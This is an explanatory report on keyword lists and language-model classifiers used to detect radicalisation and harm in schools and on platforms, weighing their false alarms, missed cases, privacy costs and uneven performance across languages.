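Since July 2015, the Prevent duty has legally required schools in Britain to consider the need to stop pupils from being drawn into terrorism. Software companies began selling them keyword lists to help. One company, Impero, developed a list of more than 1,000 terms with the Quilliam Foundation, a counter-extremism organisation. NDTV's *Schools monitoring pupils' web use with anti-radicalisation software* (2015) reports that Impero tested the list in 16 places in the UK and five in the United States.

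When a listed term appeared on a pupil's screen, the program alerted a teacher and supplied a definition. It could also save a screenshot. *Caliphate* came with a warning that, together with other terms, it might indicate support for terrorism. According to the definition of *pogrom*, searching for the word might indicate support for far-right extremism. The list also included the name of John Cantlie, a British journalist whom Islamic State had kidnapped.

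Most of these terms identify a subject, not an opinion about it. A pupil who supports Islamic State may search for *caliphate*, but so may one writing a history essay. In a class studying the persecution of Jews, nearly every search for *pogrom* would be for homework. A list like this can work reasonably well in one classroom and badly in another, even when every pupil speaks the same language.

The list also contained people's names. Al Jazeera's *UK: Keyword warning software in schools raises red flag* (2015) reports that Impero had featured Raza Nadim, a spokesman for a group that encourages Muslims to take part in politics, as an extremist in a presentation. The dispute was about who counts as an extremist, which better language software could not settle.

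Impero defended the keywords as pieces of a jigsaw that teachers would use to build up a picture over time. Quilliam conceded that the list was "not perfect" and would lead to mistakes. Teachers know their pupils and should be able to dismiss many false alarms, but each alert came with a definition that might already suggest extremism, and Impero itself said that many teachers were nervous about making the wrong judgement.

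Neither company published an error rate. Yahya Birt, an academic who studies British Islam, estimated that perhaps a couple of dozen of the country's 800,000 Muslims under 18 had joined Islamic State. Even a list that wrongly flagged only 1% of those children would produce about 8,000 false alarms, far more than the number of recruits, although schools also hope to find children long before that stage.

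Official guidance on school safety still includes keyword monitoring. *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (May 2026), a British guide, suggests that services which actively monitor keywords and other indicators may suit higher-risk schools. Smoothwall, which sells such monitoring, acknowledges that alerts can be false and argues that people need to check them. The company has a commercial interest in saying so because it promotes monitoring with human moderators, but its argument fits the evidence from elsewhere.

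### Monitoring in American schools

American schools have produced better figures because some districts keep their own records and must release them on request. Their software covers much more than extremism, so the results are only indirect evidence about radicalisation. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes an Associated Press analysis of alerts from Gaggle, a program that scans what pupils write on school accounts. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* gives figures for another district that uses Gaggle. The table compares three districts.

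| District | Period | Alerts | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | Alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils | No published share of false alarms |

In Lawrence, officials judged a little over a third of Gaggle's alerts to be correct. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's university application essay that contained the words "mental health". It also wrongly detected nudity in a photography class, and the district later adjusted the software to reduce such errors.

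The numbers of alerts are hard to compare. Polk County has more than 100,000 pupils, so it received about one alert a year for every 800 of them. In Vancouver, about one pupil in ten was the subject of an alert within a year. This roughly 80-fold difference probably comes mainly from the settings and from what each district counted, rather than from how troubled the pupils were. Polk County's figure covers only alerts that reached its school safety programme.

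Within Vancouver, the rate was higher at the arts school, where about one pupil in four triggered an alert. One pupil there was called to the principal's office over a short story with mildly violent imagery. Fiction may explain some of the higher rate, as it does with drill lyrics. The figures don't separate pupils by language or dialect, so they can't show whether speakers of African American English, for example, received more false alarms.

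An alert can harm a student even when a counsellor responds kindly. Newsday reports that Vancouver's records may have revealed to school officials that at least six students were gay or transgender, or were struggling with their gender identity. In Durham, North Carolina, an alert about self-harm reportedly led a student's family to learn something similar.

The worst outcome Lurye describes followed a joke by a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee in 2023. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her. She spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

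Software that looks for threats could reasonably flag that sentence for someone to read. The surrounding conversation made the joke much easier to recognise, but the people who handled the alert still treated it as a crime. Tennessee had recently required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the software, which should let adults step in before a problem becomes a police matter.

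School officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counsellor in Vancouver values even the false alarms as a chance to meet pupils she doesn't know. If an alert leads only to a friendly conversation, a precision of one in three may be acceptable, and preventing one suicide could justify many such conversations. The same precision is much harder to defend when alerts lead to arrests. It is also unclear from these successes how many of the pupils a teacher or friend would have noticed anyway.

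Human review is not universal either. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that monitor pupils. Ten advertised automated flagging by AI, but only six mentioned a human team that reviewed the results. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock. The websites show only what the companies advertise, not how well they do it, and schools may check alerts themselves when a company doesn't.

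### Why audits rarely find the missed cases

Public records requests reveal the alerts that a system sent, but Boston and Lawrence have no record of the threats it missed, because the software creates a record only when it flags something. Even a large random sample of unflagged posts might contain too few threats for a precise estimate of how many were missed. If one unflagged post in 10,000 were a threat, reading 100,000 would turn up only about ten. In a school, an auditor would also have to read thousands of private messages by children who were not suspected of anything.

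Private contractors hold most of the data on the accuracy of the programs schools use. The Knight Institute points out that districts can also customise the keywords. A miss rate from one district might therefore not apply to another with the same program.

Platforms are in a better position to estimate how many violations they miss because they hold both the posts they removed and those they left up. BSR reports that Meta had no specific measure of missed violations, because they are hard to measure conclusively, but did have estimates of how common violations were in the Arabic market as a whole, though not in individual countries. If such an estimate implied that 4,000 violating posts were still online, and Meta had correctly removed 6,000, the miss rate would be 40%. Meta would need to count posts instead of views, and reviewers would have to understand the dialects in the sample, or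 they would overlook the same posts that the software had.

The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish precision and recall, which would reveal the miss rate. Meta audits its systems but has declined to publish the results by language or region.

### Whether the list, the rule or the reviewer is at fault

A system can also score high accuracy in an audit while removing mostly harmless posts. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts for calling a listed person *shaheed*. If 98 do refer to a listed person, the reviewers followed the old rule 98% of the time. If only 20 of the posts praise violence, the rule's precision for praise of violence is 20%. Meta's audits check whether decisions are correct under its policies, so they would probably have produced something like the 98% figure.

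The *shaheed* case is therefore weak evidence about the quality of Meta's software. The #AlAqsa error is better evidence against word matching, because Meta's rules covered the armed group and not the mosque. In Boston, outsiders can't separate problems with the policy from problems with the matching as clearly. The police had several purposes and chose words that suited them poorly, and the records don't show which posts they considered useful.

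BSR's suspicion about Palestinian Arabic is the hardest to resolve, because the classifier was trained on reviewers' decisions. To separate the classifier's errors from the reviewers', Meta could have the classifier, its usual reviewers and Palestinian experts apply the same written rule to a random sample of Palestinian posts. Mistakes shared by the classifier and the usual reviewers would suggest a problem with the training labels, while mistakes made only by the classifier would suggest a problem with the software. If the rule required the experts to remove posts they judged harmless, that would suggest a problem with the rule.

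## Attempts to repair the methods with context and local knowledge

If the fault lies in the matching and not in the rule, one repair is to look at the words around the match. Radicalisation terms also occur in news reports, ordinary religious talk and posts that argue against extremists. Fernandez and Alani tried to separate these uses in *Contextual Semantics for Radicalisation Detection on Twitter*. They compared the contexts in which the same terms appeared in about 17,000 tweets by supporters of Islamic State and 97,000 by general users. The contexts differed, and classifiers that used them outperformed classifiers that ignored them.

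The comparison is harder than most because every tweet contained a listed term. A list that flagged them all would have had a precision of about 15%. But the two groups differed in their authors' allegiance, so a classifier could do well by learning what supporters of Islamic State usually talk about, without recognising whether a tweet praised an attack or reported it. The study also doesn't show whether the same contexts would separate the groups in another language.

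### Reading the whole post

A more recent attempt, *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), covers five languages. It keeps the Grievance Dictionary's 22 categories but replaces word matching with a model that processes the whole post. Tian and Rizoiu first examined an existing set of 2,000 test sentences in English, Dutch, German, Italian and French. Half had high scores on the word list and half were supposedly random, but all the "random" sentences scored close to zero. A truly random half would have included some sentences with listed words, so the set made the list look better than it was.

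Raters found at least a slight sign of one of the categories in 457 of the 1,000 high-scoring sentences and in 228 of the low-scoring ones, so a high score only doubled the chance of finding anything. They found moderate or strong signs in 90 and 27 sentences respectively, so the list's precision by that standard was 9%. One Italian sentence that condemned violence matched six categories.

Tian and Rizoiu then trained two versions of the same multilingual model, one on sentences alone and one on sentences with the surrounding post. They tested both on Facebook posts that at least two native speakers had rated. On sentences with almost no listed words, adding the surrounding post raised average precision from 0.14 to 0.20. The gains were largest for quotations, implied grievances and grievances that ran over several sentences.

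This is good evidence that context helps in more than one language, but 0.20 is still a low score. Averaged over the possible cut-off points, about four in five flagged sentences would be wrong. The posts were about subjects such as protests, bushfires, the World Cup and pop tours, so the test measured grievance rather than radicalisation. In a random sample, 12.9% of sentences expressed a grievance or a related state, so even a perfect detector would flag about one sentence in eight.

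Other researchers keep the list and add a language model to check its matches. In *Explain the Flag*, a program finds listed terms and a language model determines what each one means in its sentence. That can remove false alarms but can't recover a post with no listed term, so a second language model looks for attacks on identity groups without using the list. *xList-Hate* (2026) replaces the single verdict with a checklist. One question is whether the writer endorses a hateful message or is quoting, reporting or mocking it. A person who disputes a flag can see which answer caused it, an advantage that plain word lists also have. However, the answers are less reliable in languages the model handles poorly.

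### Learning the list from the community

Context helps little if the relevant word is not on the list. Hand-built lists go out of date because they are expensive to make. De Kock (2024) notes in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* that one study of pro-Islamic State language used a seven-year-old list. De Kock instead proposes finding a community's vocabulary automatically and having experts check the result.

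The method starts by comparing how often each member uses a word with how often the word occurs in 40 million ordinary Reddit posts. If a word makes up one in 1,000 of a member's words but one in 100,000 of the words in ordinary posts, the ratio is 100, and the member's score for that word is the logarithm of 100. The method repeats this for each month and compresses the resulting tables, so that each member and each word has a position in the same mathematical space. It then sorts members into five clusters and gives each word its highest score in any cluster and month. A word that only one faction uses, or that was popular for only a few weeks, can therefore still be included in the list.

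De Kock trained the program on more than four million posts from 2018, mostly from 50 Reddit forums in the "manosphere", a network of communities hostile to women. The test was to rank 1,803 words, of which 944 counted as in-group language because they appeared in existing lists or because de Kock and a specialist had judged them to be. The new method had an average precision of 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the best older method and 0.52 for a random ranking. Expanding a list of known terms with words that occur in similar contexts, as the developers of the Grievance Dictionary did, scored only 0.56.

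The test words came from existing lists and from the top choices of two competing methods, so the scores don't show how many in-group words all the methods missed. The results do show that a single list can transfer poorly between movements that share a language, a website and an enemy. Average precision fell from 0.77 to 0.63 when the program treated the whole manosphere as one community. The vocabulary rankings for incels and men's rights activists were weakly negatively correlated (−0.24), while those for pick-up artists and a related group called The Red Pill were much more similar (0.73).

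de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK*, applied the method to an incel forum and to Stormfront, using posts from 2018 to 2024. For each forum the program proposed 3,050 words, and a doctoral researcher who specialised in that community checked them. The experts confirmed 1,401 incel words (46%) and 399 Stormfront words (13%). The team had deliberately set a low threshold to obtain some wrong candidates for later tests, so these percentages understate what the method can do. They also show why nobody should use its output unchecked. Both forums are mostly in English and the experts discarded words from other languages, so the method remains untested elsewhere, although nothing in it depends on English.

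### Why in-group words show membership and not intent

The experts had to decide whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that its user belonged to the community. Under their instructions, *cope*, *alpha* and *clavicles* counted as incel language because incels use them in special senses or mention them unusually often. The experts were also told to include borderline cases. A list built this way could flag people outside the community, such as a surgeon writing about clavicles.

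Even an unmistakable in-group word is weak evidence of violence. De Kock and colleagues quote a post that consists almost entirely of incel slang and advises the reader to go to the gym. Suppose a word is 2,000 times as common among members of a forum as among other people. It is excellent evidence of membership, but if the members who plan violence use it exactly as often as the members who don't, its likelihood ratio for violence within the forum is 1.

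Very few members of manosphere forums attack anyone. *Investigating radicalisation indicators in online extremist communities* (de Kock and Hovy, 2024) reports that researchers have connected at least 15 acts of terrorism to the manosphere. The paper covers eight of its forums, which had 139,090 users. Even if 15 different attackers had all posted there, they would be about one user in 9,000.

Opponents and former members also use manosphere vocabulary. When de Kock scored the list's words in communities that criticise the manosphere, many standard manosphere terms were typical there too. In mental health forums, the most typical words from the list included *hurt*, *kill* and *harm*. An investigator who ranked users by these words could therefore flag people who had left the movement, or people in distress.

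Membership still has some value as evidence. On Stormfront, extremist slogans and symbols were the only sign that violent members showed clearly more often than non-violent ones. A learned list could also help an analyst understand a forum they already have a reason to read.

### Asking a language model what the words mean

A list of words is not enough for that last purpose, because the analyst also needs definitions. De Kock and colleagues tested whether seven language models, none released after 2024, could recognise and define the terms that the experts had confirmed. Llama 3.3 performed best, recognising incel terms with an F1 of 80.0% and Stormfront terms with an F1 of 64.4%.

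Although the model scored much lower on the Stormfront vocabulary than on the incel vocabulary, it improved more there over a program that accepted every candidate. Such a program would have scored only 23% on the Stormfront words, compared with 63% on the incel words, because so few of the Stormfront candidates were genuine. The model's incel score also depended partly on a few word parts used to form many terms, such as *-cel* and *-maxx*. Without the words that contained them, the score fell to 71.0%.

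Llama 3.3 defined the terms much more accurately with context. Experts judged 44.7% of its definitions of incel terms correct when it was given each term alone, and 90.3% when it was also given ten posts that used the term and instructions that named the forum. For Stormfront terms, the figure reached 73.5% with ten posts. De Kock and colleagues suggest that Stormfront's language is more heavily coded and often relies on acronyms, whose meaning a reader can't work out from the surrounding sentence.

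The remaining errors can be serious. In one case, the model interpreted slang for suicide as forming a romantic relationship, and a phrase for committing mass murder as emotional distress. Example posts can also be misleading. The word *apache* can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts that the program selected were about helicopters. The repair also works only after someone has found the forum and collected posts from it, so it is least useful for a new community.

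The same approach helps with harmless subcultures. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested models on 1,024 English sentences containing queer slang. In a hand-checked sample, context eliminated the completely wrong definitions, but some still lacked cultural nuances and the models stayed below human level. Moderators could use this method to try to avoid flagging reclaimed slurs, but knowing what a slur means to the people who reclaimed it does not show whether a particular writer is one of them.

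De Kock and colleagues also tried a more resource-intensive repair. They continued a multilingual model's training on millions of forum posts before teaching it to classify radical content, then tested it on COUNTER, Riabi and colleagues' set of labelled posts. The table shows the macro-F1, out of 100, averaged over five runs.

| Further training on | Call for action, English | Call for action, French | Radicalisation level, English | Radicalisation level, French |
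|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6 | 65.7 | 56.4 | 61.7 |
| Incel posts | 68.1 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| Stormfront posts | 63.8 | 65.9 | 59.6 | 57.8 |
| Both | 66.7 | 65.8 | 60.0 | 58.8 |

In English, most scores rose by two to four points. In French, scores for call for action hardly changed and those for radicalisation level got worse. Adding a second training task, such as predicting the post's ideology, changed French scores by anything from a gain of 3.2 points to a loss of 4.5. The likely reason is that the forum posts were mostly in English.

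Incel posts helped the model even though COUNTER mainly contains jihadist and far-right material. De Kock and colleagues take this to mean that radical communities share linguistic features, but the model may instead have learned more about crude, informal English. Training another version on the same number of posts from an ordinary forum, such as one about football, would have distinguished the two explanations. If the second is right, French or Arabic detectors might improve with everyday slang from those languages, which would be far easier to collect than extremist posts.

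### Newer models outside English

Most 2026 tests of newer models in other languages concern propaganda or hate speech. The closest to radicalisation is a German competition that used tweets from a right-wing extremist network. One entry, *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), had language models vote on each tweet and a model write additional examples. The instructions required each invented tweet to reflect its category clearly, so the invented tweets would have included few of the ambiguous cases that are hardest to classify. The real tweets date from 2014 to 2016, so success on them would not show that a system can classify what German extremists write now.

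In *SWARM* (2026), which covers nine languages, trained coders marked whether each of 2,183 search results supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the supporting documents, because many appeared on mainstream sites. The best language model reached an F1 of 0.73, while classifiers trained on the data reached about 0.5. Smaller language models often labelled documents that discussed a narrative as supporting it. A word list makes the same mistake when it flags a news report about Islamic State, so replacing the list with a small language model may not fix the problem.

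In *ProBel* (2026), researchers asked models whether Arabic and English texts contained propaganda. The table shows the macro-F1 for some of them.

| System | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Model trained on labelled examples | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Gemini was useful in English but no better than chance in Arabic, while the small Llama model showed the reverse. An agency could not have predicted either model's Arabic performance from its English results. The model with task-specific training performed best in both languages, and slightly better in Arabic than in English, which suggests that a lack of suitable examples, rather than Arabic itself, had limited the other models.

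The script a language is written in also matters. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) gave language models the same hateful content in Urdu script, Latin letters, English translation and a mixture of Urdu and English. The models labelled it inconsistently. Because the content stayed the same, this is stronger evidence of a language effect than a comparison of different posts would be.

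Access to the best models is also a problem. *From Triage to Impact* (2026) tested eight models on Persian hate speech. In the first stage, which sorted the content, all four commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than the four with downloadable weights. A school or police force that may not send private messages to an outside company would have to use one of the weaker models. Developers have since released stronger models of both kinds, so the scores in all these studies may already understate what current models can do. The differences between languages would need to be tested again, because in the eleven-language study, using larger guard models improved results much more in most languages than in Arabic and Hindi.

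### Defining harm by what a message does

Sabadin and colleagues want detectors to recognise acts, such as asking for secrecy, instead of wording. They draw on research into how adults groom children, including an analysis of 24 chat logs that found offenders using praise, small talk, isolation and tests of compliance. These tactics involve hardly any words that a lexicon would contain.

Sabadin and colleagues predict that a system that recognises such acts will rank harmful messages above harmless lookalikes about as well as an individual native speaker can, in every language it serves. They also predict that its performance will vary less between languages than that of a system that relies on wording. Both predictions are falsifiable, which is a strength, but testing them requires pairs of similar messages that perform different acts. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public collection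 of such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language.

The larger guard models' uneven gains are a reason for caution about the second prediction, although none of those models looks for acts. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that a program can't recognise a request for secrecy in a language it doesn't understand. They add that the grooming research is almost entirely in English and mostly uses conversations with adults posing as children.

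The approach may work less well for radicalisation than for grooming. A recruiter who isolates a teenager behaves much like a groomer, and a detector might find both the same way. But someone who comes to support a movement just by reading its forum may never receive a message that does anything harmful.

Researchers have also tried tracking forum members' behaviour over time. De Kock and Hovy used manosphere users' first posts to predict how many posts they would eventually write, how central they would become in the forum's network, and how hostile their language would get. After ten posts, the best model ranked a random pair of users correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They stress that these outcomes are possible signs of radicalisation, which they do not claim to predict.

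The method still depends on vocabulary, because it measures hostility with a list of 424 manosphere terms. The evaluation also left out everyone who wrote fewer than ten posts, although on half of the forums more than 60% of users wrote fewer than five. A high post count may even indicate a lower risk of violence, since violent members of Stormfront wrote less than the non-violent activists.

*Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence* (2026) proposes measuring how completely a writer's identity has merged with a group's. It argues that discussing a topic is not a sign of radicalisation, and it tests its program on texts from Singapore and from an online sample. Loyal soldiers and football supporters can feel this attachment too, so the measure would at best narrow a search for radicalised writers.

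All of these approaches need more personal data than a word list does. To judge whether "don't tell your mum" is sinister, a program needs to identify the sender and process the earlier messages. If it opens a 200-message chat to assess one message, it also reads the other 199, nearly all of them innocent in an ordinary family. A service could limit this by opening only conversations that contain a suspicious message, but it would first have to identify that message by its wording, and the method would lose its main advantage over a word list.

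Talat and colleagues face the same conflict, because they want researchers to follow people over time but collect as little data as possible. They recommend removing names and restricting access, and suggest techniques for training models without gathering everyone's messages in one place. These measures protect people in a research dataset, but they are less helpful to someone the police are monitoring, because the police monitor in order to identify that person.

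### What local reviewers add and what they cost

Every repair described here relied on people who knew the language or the community. Tian and Rizoiu needed native speakers to rate sentences in five languages, and Muhammad and colleagues needed them to do the same in 15 African languages. De Kock and colleagues needed sociologists who had studied incels and white supremacists for years. These are different kinds of knowledge, and a native speaker of German may understand an extremist forum no better than any other outsider.

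Such experts are scarce and cost far more than software. De Kock and colleagues paid theirs $37 an hour, while all the language model tests cost $154. Only one expert checked each full list, which the team counts as a limitation. In a pilot on 300 words from each forum, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for incel terms and 0.72 for Stormfront terms, so a second expert would have changed some entries.

Continuous review costs much more than building a list. If a service sends reviewers 1,000 posts a day in one language, and each post takes 30 seconds, reviewing every post once costs about $308 a day, or $112,000 a year, at $37 an hour. A company could afford this for Arabic or Spanish but might not pay for it in a language with a few hundred thousand speakers. The work also strains reviewers psychologically. De Kock and colleagues worked only with people who had plans to protect their mental health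 and safety.

Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to people who speak them. This uses reviewers' expensive time well, but they would miss any threat that the software classified as harmless with high confidence because it processed the dialect poorly. Reviewers would therefore also need a random sample of the posts that the software had let through.

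De Kock found that the use of incel and other manosphere terms changed less over nine months than that of equally common ordinary words, perhaps because members want to use the terms correctly. Established terms on a list may therefore need only an occasional check. But the 2018 list can't contain words that incels invented in 2024, and language models have the same problem with words coined after their training ends.

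Updating a lexicon also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a police force adds 100 terms in June and flags twice as many posts in July, the forum may have become more extreme, or the longer list may be matching more posts. Running the old and new versions on the same posts for a month would show how much of the rise came from the new terms. Local reviewers could then read the posts that only the new version flagged.
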